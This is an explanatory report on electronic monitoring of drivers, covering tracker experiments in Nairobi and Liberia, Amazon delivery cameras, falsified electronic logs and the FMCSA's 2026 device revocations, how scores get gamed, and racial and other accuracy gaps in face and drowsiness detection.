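In the model, drivers gained from monitoring if the burden rose by less than 10%, and lost more than owners gained if it rose by more than 25%. When the researchers also made the model match the observed changes in profit and drivers' income, the burden came out 9% lower than before and both drivers and owners gained. They consider this result unlikely given the longer hours. The $31 loss to drivers is therefore a reasonable guess rather than a measurement, and the abstract of the 2024 article does not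 mention it.

The owners' gain is also uncertain. At the end of the study, they were willing to pay an average of about $45 for the tracking system, which is only about ten days' extra profit at the $4.40 a day they were apparently making in months four and five. They may have been short of cash or doubted that the gains would last.

Drivers' own views of the tracker were much more positive than the model's results. Kelley and colleagues surveyed them by text message six months after the study, and 60% replied. Of those, 96% preferred driving with the tracker (UC Santa Cruz gives 98%). About a quarter said it had improved their relationship with the owner, and 3% said the relationship had got worse because of it. Drivers may have told the researchers what they wanted to hear. By the time of the survey, the owners in the comparison group had also had access to the data, so the responses cannot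 be used to compare the two groups.

Still, the drivers had a plausible reason to like being monitored. Owners tended to suspect all drivers because some had behaved very badly, and an honest driver could not prove that he had had a bad day. In a game with real money at the end of the study, owners who had seen the data entrusted their drivers with about 34 shillings more than the 152 shillings that other owners did. The model does not count relief from suspicion as a benefit.

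### Safer for the vehicle or for the passengers

Kelley and colleagues describe the result as "lower risk taking", which can mislead because risk in their model includes anything that may cost the owner money, such as a fine for leaving the licensed route. A driver who stops using a potholed shortcut takes less risk in this sense without making passengers any safer.

In the 2019 draft, speeding, harsh braking and sharp turning did not change. The researchers recorded 41 accidents in six months and found no clear effect. With so few, the monitored group would have needed fewer than half as many accidents as the other group to rule out chance, so a moderate change in either direction could have gone unnoticed. Adego, Demeke and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of incentive structures on driver behavior and urban road safety*, summarise the published article as finding less speeding. Even if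 that is right, it does not establish that there were fewer accidents, and the longer days could have offset some of the benefit. (In American trucks, Blanco and colleagues found that the risk of a crash or near-crash rose with the total time worked.)

The owners apparently used the data that saved them money but ignored much of the safety data that would have protected other people, although both were in the same app. This may be because a fast matatu collects more fares for the owner too.

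Paying the driver directly worked better, but the improvement faded quickly. In *Safer Driving for a Price*, Schönholzer, Lane and Kelley (2026) tested payments for safe driving on 203 Kenyan minibuses. Speeding fell by 29% and harsh braking by 13%, with little sign that drivers moved their bad driving to other times or places.

Adego and colleagues ran a similar pilot with 50 minibus drivers in Addis Ababa. Some drivers could earn a weekly bonus of 1,000 birr, less 100 birr for every speeding or braking alert. The payments had no clear effect, although the pilot was too small to rule one out. The design may also have weakened the incentive, because a driver with ten alerts by Wednesday had already lost the whole bonus for that week.

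### Hired drivers and owner-drivers

The economists George Baker and Thomas Hubbard used historical data to study an earlier change in American trucking, when carriers began installing on-board computers. They found that the computers raised productivity. According to Kelley and colleagues, Baker and Hubbard also found that carriers with the computers relied more on hired drivers and less on drivers who owned their trucks.

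A carrier can encourage careful driving by having drivers own their trucks or by monitoring them. Once a computer records how a hired driver treats the truck, the carrier no longer needs the driver to own it. The driver avoids the cost and risk of buying a truck but gives up some independence. Holzhacker and colleagues found a related change, with more self-employed drivers leaving the industry or becoming subcontractors after electronic logs became compulsory.

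The carriers in Baker and Hubbard's study chose whether to buy the computers, so other differences between carriers could explain part of the result. Nairobi saw no similar change in vehicle ownership, but few drivers there could have owned a vehicle anyway, because a matatu cost about $6,700, or roughly 700 days of a driver's take-home pay.

### Drivers who already worked hard

In *Monitoring and Intrinsic Motivation*, de Rochambeau (2017) ran an experiment with 150 trucks in Liberia, offering managers free satellite trackers for a randomly chosen group of them. Before that, managers usually did not know where a truck was until it arrived, and drivers could easily blame mud and heavy rain for being late.

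In de Rochambeau's study, trackers raised average trip speeds by 58%. Monitored drivers took shorter breaks, which may explain much of the increase, since average speed depends partly on time spent stopped. Accidents and maintenance costs did not rise. The figures come from interviews with managers and drivers, because the trucks in the comparison group had no trackers, but the result held with either group's estimates.

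Few drivers had a direct financial reason to hurry. Only 21% received any performance pay, and it made up less than 5% of their wages. The companies therefore probably got most of the benefit of faster trips, unless managers later raised basic pay.

Managers refused the free trackers for 35% of the trucks, which suggests that monitoring does not always help the employer. They mostly put trackers on the trucks of drivers who were slower, broke more rules or got on badly with the manager. These drivers also tended to come from a different county from the manager, and in Liberia county of origin matters in much the same way as ethnicity. Managers may have judged their drivers accurately, but distrust of outsiders could also have influenced whom they monitored.

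Drivers who had performed well before the experiment gained little or no speed from monitoring. They became less satisfied with their jobs, followed fewer of the company's rules and took worse care of their trucks. De Rochambeau suggests that some people work hard partly to show their manager that they do so without being forced. A tracker prevents this, because the manager can no longer tell a committed driver from one who fears being caught.

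This explanation fits the evidence, but splitting the drivers of 150 trucks into better and worse leaves small groups. Other explanations are also possible. A good driver might resent the tracker as an insult or expect the manager to use it unfairly.

The Nairobi and Liberian results may be compatible. A monitoring record can help a good worker whose employer distrusts everyone, but installing a tracker can damage the trust if the employer already trusts that worker. Experienced American truckers who say that cameras make them feel like criminals are more like the better Liberian drivers than the drivers in Nairobi.

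### Stress, satisfaction and resignations

Evidence from other occupations suggests that monitoring has small average effects. Siegel, König and Lazar (2022) combined 233 results from 70 groups of workers in a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of earlier studies. On a scale from −1 to 1, electronic monitoring had a correlation of 0.11 with stress, −0.10 with job satisfaction and −0.01, or practically zero, with performance. Another meta-analysis, by Ravid and colleagues (2022), also found more stress and no evidence of better performance.

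A correlation of 0.11 between monitoring and stress is modest. If half of a workforce were monitored, the average monitored worker would be more stressed than about 59% of the unmonitored ones, compared with 50% if monitoring and stress were unrelated. But this correlation is an average across very different jobs and kinds of monitoring. Some studies have found that workers do better and feel better when employers use monitoring to help them improve. The average may also understate the effect of a camera that films a person's face for a whole shift.

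The lack of an average effect on performance is consistent with the findings from Nairobi and Liberia, because monitoring should raise effort most where the employer knew very little beforehand and could act on the new information. A call-centre manager who can already hear the workers learns less from software than a matatu owner learns from a tracker.

It is much less clear how many people resign because of monitoring. Sum, Shi and Fox (2025), in *It's Always a Losing Game*, analysed 200 posts from work-related Reddit forums and interviewed ten employees and managers. Workers described stress and distrust, and some had quit. But people who post about surveillance are likely to be unusually unhappy with it, and 70 of the posts came from the "antiwork" forum. The study is therefore good evidence about why people leave, but it can't be used to estimate how many do. The Nairobi experiment can't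 settle this either, because only 26 drivers and owners parted ways during it.

The number of veterans who leave matters if novices replace them. Suppose a carrier's novices crash twice as often as its veterans, and cameras lower everyone's crash rate by 10%. If the cameras caused more than about 11% of the jobs to pass from veterans to novices, the carrier would have more crashes than before. Levy's interviews cannot show whether the share is 1% or 15%. A large carrier could find out by installing cameras at its depots in random order and comparing resignations by length of service.

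### Cameras and delivery quotas at Amazon

Amazon monitors both how its van drivers drive and how fast they work. Rosenblum (2026), in the opinion piece *Amazon Workers Step Into Orwell’s “1984” Every Time They Enter Delivery Vans*, puts their number in the United States at about 250,000. Drivers start a shift by logging in to a phone app with facial recognition. The app sets out the route, the packages and the order of delivery, and a Netradyne camera on the windscreen monitors the driver on the way. Rosenblum argues that the system is meant to keep people working at "breakneck speeds", while Amazon presents the cameras as safety equipment.

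Both descriptions could be accurate, because a camera can make each manoeuvre safer while the route keeps the driver in a hurry. On a hypothetical route of 180 stops in nine hours, or three minutes per stop, a driver saves ten seconds at each stop by leaving the seat belt off between nearby houses. When the camera starts to flag this, the driver buckles up and loses 30 minutes over the day.

If Amazon removed about ten stops from the route, the driver would be safer and no worse off. If the route stayed the same, the driver would have to make up the half hour, perhaps by skipping a break or running to the door. The camera would record an improvement in either case, but it would not record a fall on someone's front steps.

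Removing ten stops would shorten the route by about 5%, close to the percentage the Nairobi owners took off their drivers' targets. Each of those owners dealt with one driver and saved money directly when that driver was gentler on the vehicle. At Amazon, the contractor who coaches a driver about seat belts may have little power over the length of the route.

Comparing workers with one another can make the pressure worse. Sum and colleagues paraphrase a worker's post saying that warehouses, delivery companies and call centres discipline people who fall below the average speed. According to the post, everyone then cuts corners to keep up, which raises the average and makes the next week's standard harder to meet. No one can slow down without risking discipline unless the others slow down too.

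To tell whether Amazon's drivers are better off with the cameras, researchers would need records of strains, falls and missed breaks as well as crash figures. They would also need to know how many stops each route had before and after the cameras were installed.

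## How drivers, carriers and vendors game the measurements

A delivery driver who cannot finish the route while driving as the camera requires can save time on whatever it does not record. Long-haul truckers have a similar problem when their legal hours run out before the trip ends. Some speed up, which leaves the log accurate. Others keep driving past the limit and falsify the log, sometimes with help from the carrier or the company that sold the device. In November 2026, the FMCSA removed a record 133 logging devices from its register and accused some vendors of erasing driving time for their customers. Inspectors catch only some false logs, so nobody knows how common they are.

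### Who falsifies logs

Drivers falsify logs mainly to protect their pay. Paper logs were so easy to falsify that people in the industry often called them "comic books", as Lockridge reports in *How ATA Wants to Fix ELD Certification* (2026). Electronic logs are harder to falsify, but drivers can still do it by inventing a co-driver. A truck with two drivers can legally keep moving while one of them rests, so one driver's 18 hours at the wheel can look legal if the log divides them between two names.

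Drivers also interfere with equipment to protect their privacy. The motives of those who covered the camera in Hickman and Hanowski's trial were probably mixed, since a covered lens hides a phone as well as a face. (Drivers who conceal sleep apnoea from a medical examiner are protecting their pay too.)

A carrier often gains more from a false log than the driver does. If the carrier charges $2 a mile and pays the driver 60 cents, two illegal hours at 55 mph bring in $220, of which the driver gets $66. A critic quoted in Heavy Duty Trucking said that some carriers, many of them run from overseas, erase a driver's hours overnight by crediting part of the trip to someone else. The driver then appears rested in the morning and, to refuse the next load, has to tell the dispatcher that the company's record is false.

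Vendors earn a fee for each truck and usually pay nothing if it crashes, so they can attract dishonest customers at little cost. *133 ELDs Revoked as ATA Pushes Certification Reform* (Lockridge, 2026) lists what the FMCSA says it found. Some vendors allegedly let carriers call a support line to erase driving time and create rest periods while the truck was on the road. Some allegedly uploaded falsified logs during roadside inspections. Others produced logs that showed trucks travelling at up to 130 mph. At that speed, a 260-mile trip that took four hours at 65 mph would appear as only two hours of driving.

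*Cracking down on fraud* (Garner-Bunch, 2026) describes a driver showing Derek Barrs, the FMCSA's administrator, how a vendor can reset the driver's logs. A driver could falsify paper logs alone, but changing the time that a device has recorded usually takes someone with access to the vendor's system, who can do it for many trucks.

### How common false logs are

After the mandate took effect, the FMCSA cited a compliance rate of over 99%. Its then acting head, Jim Mullen, also acknowledged "some instances of fraud and abuse", according to The Truckers Report. Both statements could be true, because the compliance rate depends on the violations inspectors find, so a convincing false log counts as compliance. If carriers were already editing logs in 2018, the fall in hours violations that Scott and colleagues found would overstate the fall in hours worked.

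Falsified logs were among the most common driver violations in 2025, according to Transport Topics' *CVSA Will Target ELD Tampering in May Roadcheck*. The Commercial Vehicle Safety Alliance (CVSA), the inspectors' association, therefore made tampering a focus of its three-day inspection campaign in May 2026. Inspectors examined 54,575 vehicles and drivers across North America, according to FleetOwner's *CVSA releases 2026 Roadcheck results highlighting vehicle and driver violations* (2026). They may have missed a good deal of tampering, because Overdrive described inspectors as "behind the curve" on the newest methods, which include paying overseas services to hack electronic logging devices (ELDs).

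If inspectors recognise one tampered log in five and cite 1% of drivers for tampering, the true share is 5%. If better training then lets them recognise two in five, citations will double even though drivers cheat no more often. The CVSA issued new guidance on tampering in March 2026, so an increase in citations that year would be weak evidence that cheating had grown. Comparing the logs of randomly chosen trucks with fuel receipts and toll records would give a better estimate.

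### The removals of 2026

On 12 November, the FMCSA revoked 121 devices and vendors voluntarily withdrew another 12. Some reports give the combined total of 133, but FleetOwner's *FMCSA removes 121 electronic logging devices from registered ELD list* (2026) counts only the revocations. Carriers have 60 days, until about 11 January 2027, to replace a revoked device. After that, inspectors can order drivers who still use one off the road.

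Earlier removals that year were much smaller. FleetOwner's *Carriers face enforcement risk after FMCSA revokes TruckStaff ELD* (2026) reports one removal in June, and FleetOwner's *FMCSA revokes 10 ELDs and gives carriers 60 days to replace devices* (2026) reports ten more in July. In mid-August, Heavy Duty Trucking's *FMCSA* (2026) listed 15. These may include the five that FleetOwner's *Five electronic logging devices removed from FMCSA registry over compliance issues* (2026) reported a week earlier.

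None of these totals measures fraud. The FMCSA can revoke a device model for failing technical standards even if nobody has used it to cheat, and a revoked model might be in a few trucks or thousands.

Removing a device from the register may also achieve little if its software stays on the market. In *The Hidden Problem Behind FMCSA's ELD Revocations*, Wilkens (2026) reports that dozens of registered devices may run on the same software under different brand names. Wilkens heads cybersecurity at the National Motor Freight Traffic Association (NMFTA), a trade group whose researchers examined the register. The critic in Heavy Duty Trucking said that vendors who lose their registration copy their code and start a new company the following week. Some carriers similarly re-register as new companies to escape a bad safety record. Overdrive calculated that one network of these "chameleon" carriers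 had a crash rate four times the industry's.

If the FMCSA knew which products shared code, it could check all of them whenever it found a way to erase driving time in one. Shared code does not prove that every vendor allows cheating, because one vendor's staff may edit the logs by hand and another company selling the same product may refuse to.

### Who should certify the devices

American manufacturers certify their own electronic logging devices (ELDs). The FMCSA added some safeguards to the approval process in late 2025 but kept self-certification. The ATA wants independent testing, as in Canada. The CVSA also supports independent certification, as Transport Topics reports in *ATA, CVSA Call for Third-Party ELD Certification*. According to Lockridge, the ATA's working group on fraud made six recommendations in November 2026, and the ATA believes the FMCSA could adopt three of them fairly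 quickly without new regulations. The ATA also wants certified devices to be reviewed repeatedly as technology changes, according to FleetOwner's *ATA unveils roadmap to strengthen ELD integrity and combat fraud* (2026).

In *White-labeled and vulnerable*, Ohr also gives a security reason for having outsiders test logging devices, which connect to the engine. At a hacker conference, the NMFTA showed how attackers can manipulate truck systems, including the brake controllers. Testers could look for such weaknesses in the devices as well as for ways to alter the log.

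Before the mandate, the PIT Group already offered paid independent testing to vendors who wanted to stand out from those that certified themselves, according to Heavy Duty Trucking. Such testing helps carriers that want a trustworthy device, but carriers that want to cheat will buy an untested one. Independent certification would have to be compulsory to prevent fraud.

Compulsory testing could still miss much of the log editing. A laboratory examines one version of a device, but carriers allegedly arranged some edits by calling a support line, and a vendor could start editing logs after passing the test. Checking logs from working trucks would probably catch more. A simple search for impossible speeds would have flagged the 130 mph trips, although vendors would presumably learn to produce more plausible logs. The FMCSA does not keep the log data, so to run these checks it would have to collect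 far more information about where drivers go, or pay someone else to do so.

The ATA has a commercial interest in stricter rules, but so do honest owner-operators, who also lose freight to cheats. Their association, OOIDA, opposed the mandate but supported the November removals (Guthrie, 2026, *ATA, OOIDA back FMCSA ELD removals*).

### Whether tampering causes crashes

The ATA supported its proposals with a figure from a CVSA study, which Lockridge (2026) describes in *ELD Tampering Associated With Higher Crash Rates and Out of Service Rates*. The CVSA took American inspections from the May campaign and added two years of each carrier's crash records and inspection results. It estimated that carriers that inspectors had cited for tampering had a crash rate 55.7% higher than the rest.

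Tampering probably causes some crashes, because it lets drivers work longer hours and tired drivers crash more. But the CVSA warned that it had found only an association between tampering and crashes. FleetOwner's *CVSA study links ELD tampering to higher crash rates and OOS violations* (2026) reports that inspectors ordered drivers off the road at a rate of 7.31% at carriers cited for tampering, compared with 3.42% at other carriers. Inspectors also ordered more of the cited carriers' vehicles off the road. Tampering with logs doesn't cause vehicle defects, so these carriers probably neglect safety in other ways too.

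Neglect alone could produce the whole difference, even if tampering had no effect on crashes. Suppose badly run carriers crash twice as often as well-run ones, and make up three-quarters of the carriers that tamper and one-eighth of those that don't. The carriers that tamper would then average 1.75 times the crash rate of a well-run carrier, and the others 1.125 times, so the average rate would be 56% higher among those that tamper.

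The crash records cover two years and the inspections only three days, so a carrier may not have been tampering when its trucks crashed. Mileage could also explain some of the gap if the CVSA measured crashes per truck. A fleet that used illegal hours to drive 20% further would then have 20% more crashes at the same risk per mile, and other trucks would have had many of those extra crashes if they had carried the freight instead. But some carriers without citations were probably tampering undetected, which would make the reported gap too small.

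*Why Enforcement Matters* (Teoh, 2025) describes a stronger design for studying what raises crash risk. For each truck that had crashed, the researchers chose a second truck of the same type at about the same place, time of day and part of the week, and inspectors gave it the same full inspection. This controls for differences in roads and traffic, but not in how well carriers are run.

Researchers could also use the January deadline as a test, by checking whether crashes fall among carriers that have to give up a revoked device, relative to similar carriers that keep theirs. If many of the carriers that gave up a device switched to another one that permits editing, the study would underestimate the effect.

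### Gaming with accurate records

Drivers can also game a measurement without falsifying anything, for example by "driving softer" to avoid triggering a camera. Sum and colleagues cite research on London bus drivers who changed how they drove to avoid being flagged or to beat their previous scores. The employer wants this if the score covers everything that matters, but otherwise drivers may neglect what it leaves out, which economists call the multitasking problem.

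Let *m* be the minutes per shift a driver spends on care that the score measures, such as slowing early for junctions. Let *u* be the minutes spent on care it does not measure, such as walking round the truck before reversing. The driver has 50 minutes for both, so *m* + *u* = 50. Suppose the safety value is 10√*m* + 10√*u*. Because of the square roots, the first few minutes of each kind of care do the most good.

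A driver who only wants to be safe will spend 25 minutes on each, for a value of 50 + 50 = 100. Now suppose the carrier adds a bonus worth 60√*m* to the driver, who will then try to maximise 70√*m* + 10√*u*. At the even split, one more minute of *m* is worth about 7 to the driver, and one more minute of *u* about 1. The driver therefore moves time from *u* to *m* until another minute of either is worth the same, at *m* = 49 and *u* = 1. Measured care has risen from 50 to 70, but the total has fallen from 100 to 80.

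The same bonus could help with a careless driver who spends only four minutes on each kind of care, producing a value of 40. If the bonus persuades this driver to spend 49 minutes on *m* and one on *u*, the value doubles to 80, even though unmeasured care has fallen. De Rochambeau found something similar in Liberia, where monitoring sped up the slower drivers while the best ones took worse care of their trucks.

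Measurement also does no harm if the two kinds of care don't compete. For example, putting a phone away takes almost no time and leaves the driver more attention for the mirrors.

A carrier could also start measuring *u*, perhaps by requiring a photograph of the space behind the truck. Whether this helps depends on where the driver finds the time. Suppose the driver also takes a 25-minute rest break, which adds 10√25 = 50 to the safety value.

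| What the score covers | *m* | *u* | Rest | Safety value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 25 | 25 | 25 | 150 |
| *m* only | 49 | 1 | 25 | 130 |
| *m* and *u*, with the time taken from *m* | 25 | 25 | 25 | 150 |
| *m* and *u*, with the time taken from rest | 49 | 25 | 1 | 130 |

If the carrier rewards both kinds of care equally and the break is protected, the driver returns to the even split and the broader measure works. But if the bonus still requires 49 minutes of *m*, the driver may take the missing 24 minutes from the break. The truck is then no safer than it was with the narrower score, because the driver now neglects rest instead of the walk round the truck.

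Measuring the break as well would not solve this, because the three tasks would need 99 minutes and the driver has 75. The carrier would have to accept a lower *m* or allow more time for the trip.

A broader measure also fails if the driver can satisfy it without taking any care, such as by photographing the ground without looking at it. Sum and colleagues cite earlier studies that found call-centre workers leaving the line open after hanging up, or pretending to talk, to improve their figures.

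### Fraud and reasonable resistance

Falsifying a log and covering a camera in the sleeping berth both defeat monitoring, but only the first deceives anyone. An inspector who trusts a false log may send an exhausted driver back into traffic. A driver who covers the lens to sleep hides nothing that affects other road users, and the covering is obvious to anyone who checks the footage. Canada's privacy commissioner took a similar view of rest when it found Trimac's off-duty recording disproportionate.

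It therefore matters whether someone has created a false record, and whether the hidden information concerns a danger to others. Covering the camera while driving can hide a phone in the driver's hand, so an employer has good reason to forbid it even though it creates no false record. A driver who exceeds the legal hours by 15 minutes to reach a safe parking place, and writes down why, breaks a rule but deceives nobody. A driver who logs unpaid waiting as rest may have a genuine grievance, but the log is still false and the driver may be too tired to drive safely later.

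Some resistance makes the record more accurate. Sum and colleagues describe gig workers who collect their own data to check whether platforms have paid them correctly. A trucker's own dashboard camera can serve a similar purpose. They also cite the sociologist Gary Marx's list of 11 ways to resist surveillance, which includes open refusal and contesting the rules as well as blocking and distorting the data.

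Acting in secret is not proof of fraud, because a driver who refuses monitoring openly can lose the job. A driver may quietly cover the bunk camera because complaining about it seems riskier. Sum and colleagues add that such individual tactics leave the employer's power intact, and that workers risk discipline or dismissal if caught.

Blame is also hard to assign when a carrier or vendor alters the log. Since 1 April 2026, inspectors who find a log falsified by tampering have ordered the driver off the road, according to Overdrive's *ELD tampering officially an out-of-service violation* (2026). That makes sense as a safety measure, because a tired driver is dangerous whoever changed the record. But a driver whose carrier edited the log overnight should not later be punished as harshly as one who paid for the edit. Drivers are often the first to know that a log is false, and they have little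 reason to report it if they expect to be blamed.

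## Errors and discrimination in driver monitoring

A monitoring record can be wrong even when nobody has tampered with it, and the errors harm some drivers more than others. Cameras and their software misread some faces and bodies more often than others. A score can penalize a driver for working nights, driving in a city or having an old van, although the employer often decides all three. Managers can also watch some drivers more closely than others, or punish them more for the same driving. Tests of face and drowsiness detection have found large gaps in accuracy between groups, but mostly in software other than the products carriers buy.

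### Whose faces the software misreads

A drowsiness detector's false alarms annoy alert drivers and may lead to discipline, while its missed alarms leave drowsy drivers unwarned and endanger everyone nearby. A group of drivers can have a higher rate of one error without a higher rate of the other, so a single accuracy figure is a poor guide to fairness.

Most camera software has to find the face before it can judge the eyes. In *Performance Differentials in Deployed Biometric Systems Caused by Open-Source Face Detectors*, Cook, Cuffney and colleagues (2025) tested two photo kiosks for travellers on 624 volunteers, whose skin tone they measured with a colour meter. One kiosk photographed all but one of them. The other used an older, freely available face detector. After adjustment for other factors, its estimated failure rate was 0.28% for people with the lightest skin in the sample and 24.34%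 for those with the darkest. It also failed more often for older people and for those wearing glasses or head coverings.

The same detector had no such trouble with carefully posed photographs, so a developer who tested it only on those would have missed the problem. Conditions in a cab are more like those at the kiosk, because the light changes and drivers move their heads. But many driver cameras use infrared lamps, and skin pigment absorbs less infrared than visible light, so the gap in a truck may be smaller. A newer detector also did better in the study.

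In November 2026, ALFIE's *Who does drowsiness detection protect?* described a European-funded research project's audit of six drowsiness models. The researchers used about 2,000 images, half of them showing drowsy drivers, and tested each model on full and cropped images. They scored the models from 0 to 100 on F1, which combines the share of drowsy drivers a model detects with the share of its alarms that are correct. In every test, scores for the best-served and worst-served ethnic groups differed by 27 to 42 points. African and Middle Eastern drivers were most often among the worst served.

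Drowsiness detection models performed significantly worse on drivers with glasses in 9 of the 12 tests. They performed better on bearded drivers in 9, which suggests that they had learned accidental patterns in their training images, since a beard doesn't make tiredness easier to see. One model missed 31% of drowsy women but only 15% of drowsy men, a difference that couldn't be seen from its overall accuracy.

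These gaps may not apply to commercial detectors. Five of the models were free and public, and two performed close to chance. The audit also used still images, while a fleet system can track eyelid movement over time. If the 2,000 images show far fewer than 2,000 people, a few hard-to-read faces could account for much of a group's result.

In *The Dangers of Drowsiness Detection*, Grzelak and Brandao (2021) audited a model that tracks blinks over time, using videos that 60 people took of themselves when alert, less alert and drowsy. In one test, the reported percentages imply that the model classed 7 of 8 Middle Eastern participants as drowsy when they felt only less alert, compared with 2 of 10 white participants. It never classed a fully alert Middle Eastern participant as drowsy. Such errors would therefore matter most late in a shift, when many drivers are a little tired. However, the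 groups were very small, and participants rated their own drowsiness. The model was more accurate for women than for men, whereas most of ALFIE's tests favoured men, so there is no consistent pattern by sex.

Narrow training data probably explain part of the problem. Ngxande, Tapamo and Burke (2019), in *Detecting inter-sectional accuracy differences in driver drowsiness detection algorithms*, trained models on three public datasets. All of them scored at least 85% on images held back from the same datasets. On 30,348 images of South African faces, the models trained on the two smallest datasets, with videos of 18 and 14 people, scored 50%, no better than chance. The model trained on about 2,400 people did much better but still seemed to fail on some dark-skinned faces. The South African images came from online videos and probably differed in lighting and camera angle too, so skin colour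 can't explain the whole drop.

According to the review *Challenges of Driver Drowsiness Prediction* (2021), participants in the typical study were 28 or 29 years old on average, much younger than most truck drivers. Most studies included only one ethnic group, and many did not report ethnicity at all.

### Eye shape and the direction of gaze

Some detectors treat the eyes as closed when the opening between the eyelids falls below a fixed size. If the limit is 2.4 mm, a driver whose eyes normally open to 12 mm has to close them by 80% to reach it. A driver whose eyes normally open to 6 mm has to close them by only 60%, which could happen while squinting into the sun.

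Must Share News' *AI mistakenly flags man in China for driving while fatigued* describes a man who borrowed his sister's Xiaomi car in June 2025 and got more than 20 warnings in a single trip. The warnings stopped when he forced his eyes wide open. His sister did not have the problem in the same car. Xiaomi's customer service called the system's response normal and said he could switch the feature off, which an employed driver may not be allowed to do.

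Similar complaints about Xpeng cars had spread in 2022. One owner lost points on the car's driving score, according to Carscoops' *Some cars driver monitoring systems think Chinese drivers are asleep* (2022). Yicai Global's *Driver monitoring systems need to be optimized to detect small eyes* reports that a motoring commentator had the same trouble in cars from other brands, including a Voyah that blew cold air at his face in winter to keep him awake. Several of these brands are Chinese, so the problem isn't limited to equipment designed for other markets.

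A system can measure each driver's normal eye opening before the trip instead of applying one fixed limit to everyone. *Improving Driver Drowsiness Detection via Personalized EAR/MAR Thresholds and CNN-Based Classification* (2026) reports that this raised accuracy by 2–3%. That small average gain could reflect a large benefit for a few drivers. For example, if the fixed limit works no better than guessing for 5% of drivers and calibration makes detection perfect for them, overall accuracy rises by only 2.5 percentage points. However, if a driver is already tired during calibration, the baseline will be wrong.

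Distraction alerts depend on where the driver is looking. Akgül, Şahin and Kalkan (2026), in *Investigating Bias and Fairness in Appearance-based Gaze Estimation*, tested five programs that estimate gaze direction from ordinary images. On the dataset used to train them, the average error was 0.8 to 1.5 degrees larger for Black people than for white people. On a second dataset, four of the five were less accurate for Black people, by up to 4.4 degrees. At 70 cm from the eyes, 4.4 degrees is about 5 cm, which could be enough for the software to mistake a glance at the speedometer for a glance at a phone beside it.

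Akgül and colleagues also tried three standard remedies, which repeat images of under-represented groups or give them more weight in training, but none improved fairness consistently. Their significance tests treat every video frame as independent evidence, although many frames show the same person, so the smaller gaps between groups are less certain than they appear.

Buyers of new cars get some protection from Euro NCAP, which rates car safety in Europe. To earn points for driver monitoring under Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving Driver Engagement Protocol* (2026), a manufacturer must show that its system works for all skin types, for ages from 16–18 up to 80, and for eyelid openings from 6 to 12 mm. It must also work with clear glasses, face masks and long beards. If a hat or dark sunglasses stop the system from working, it must notify the driver within ten seconds. A system can meet these requirements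 and still work better for some drivers than for others, and much of the evidence comes from the manufacturer's own dossier. The protocol also doesn't cover cameras that a carrier adds to its trucks.

### Two drivers with different false-alarm rates

An invented example shows how a small difference in error rates can affect two people's jobs. Two drivers each spend 100,000 minutes at the wheel, roughly eight months of full-time driving, and are dangerously drowsy for 100 of those minutes (0.1%). The detector catches 90% of the drowsy minutes for both. It wrongly flags 1% of the other minutes for Driver A and 2% for Driver B, whose eyes it reads less well.

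A human reviewer then checks every alarm and confirms 90% of the true ones and 5% of the false ones. In the last row, the reviewer also finds Driver B's eyes harder to read and confirms 10% of Driver B's false alarms.

| | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver A, no review | 90 | 999 | 8% |
| Driver B, no review | 90 | 1,998 | 4% |
| Driver A, after review | 81 | 50 | 62% |
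| Driver B, after review | 81 | 100 | 45% |
| Driver B, reviewer also less accurate | 81 | 200 | 29% |

Without review, driver B gets twice as many false alarms as driver A for the same driving. Review removes most of these false alarms, but B still has twice as many as A. If the carrier disciplines anyone with more than 150 confirmed alarms in the period, it will discipline B but not A, although both were drowsy for the same 100 minutes.

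Review does not reduce the number of false alarms drivers hear if the alarm sounds in the cab before anyone checks it. B still hears about 12 in a ten-hour driving day, compared with A's six, and may start to ignore the alarms. Review also cannot catch drowsy minutes that the detector missed, and here the reviewer wrongly rejects another nine true alarms.

Heavy Duty Trucking's *Lytx Fatigue Detection Technology Uses AI, Human Reviews* reports that Lytx, the camera vendor, claims professional review makes its fatigue alerts 90% accurate, compared with less than 50% for other products. If "accuracy" means the share of alerts that are true, a reviewer in the example could reach 90% for Driver A by confirming only about 1% of false alarms, but the same reviewer would reach 82% for Driver B. A carrier would therefore need separate figures for different groups as well as the average.

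### Pa Edrissa Manjang and Uber Eats

Facial recognition software can also determine whether someone is allowed to work. Uber Eats couriers, for example, take selfies that software compares with earlier photos. Pa Edrissa Manjang, a Black courier in Oxfordshire, had worked through the Uber Eats app since November 2019 and repeatedly had trouble with these checks. In 2021 the company removed him from the platform, citing "continued mismatches" between his photos.

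Britain's Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC), which helped to fund the case along with the App Drivers and Couriers Union, gives its history in *Uber Eats courier wins payout with help of equality watchdog*. Manjang went to an employment tribunal in October 2021. He claimed indirect race discrimination, harassment and victimisation, according to Moss (2024), in *Uber Eats settles driver’s facial recognition discrimination claim*. Uber asked the tribunal to throw out the case or make him pay a deposit to continue. The tribunal refused in 2022 and largely confirmed its decision in September 2023.

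Uber and Manjang settled in March 2024 for an undisclosed sum, months before a 17-day final hearing was due to start, so no tribunal decided whether the software was biased or whether Uber had discriminated. Moss nonetheless describes the technology as "ethnically-biased". Uber had restored Manjang's access long before the settlement but never fully explained how it reached that decision.

Uber and the EHRC give different impressions of how much humans were involved. Biometric Update's *Uber Eats settles driver’s biometric ID verification discrimination case* quotes an Uber representative as saying the check "includes robust human review". The EHRC says an automated process followed the failed check, and that Uber neither told Manjang about the steps leading to his suspension nor gave him an effective way to challenge it. Both accounts could be true if a person looked at the photos but Manjang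 had no way to reach that person.

The union also complained about how often the app asked for selfies, calling the frequency racial harassment, according to BBC News' *Payout for Uber Eats driver over face scan bias case*. Differences in error rates matter more when checks are frequent. If the app wrongly rejects 1% of genuine selfies, a courier who takes 20 a month has an 18% chance of at least one failure that month, assuming each failure is independent. At 3%, the chance is 46%. The gap between these chances grows further if a failure leads the app to ask for more selfies.

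### Scores that depend on the shift and the route

An accurate sensor can still produce an unfair score. City routes require more braking, and a driver with an old van may record more harsh stops because its brakes grab. At many companies, senior drivers choose their shifts first, and newcomers get the night shifts. If the newcomers are more often young or recent immigrants, a rule that deducts points for night driving will lower those groups' scores more, even though it applies to everyone.

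A rule that deducts points for night driving may reflect real risk, since driving at night is more dangerous. Whether that justifies the deduction depends on how the score is used. An insurer needs to know the total risk, whoever chose the shift. A carrier that uses the score to set a driver's pay should count only what the driver can control, because the carrier assigned the shift.

Carriers can reduce the problem by comparing drivers on the same shift and route. Suppose drivers at a depot average three hard brakes per 1,000 miles by day and six by night. A day driver with a rate of four is a third above the day average, and a night driver with a rate of five is a sixth below the night average, even though the day driver brakes hard less often.

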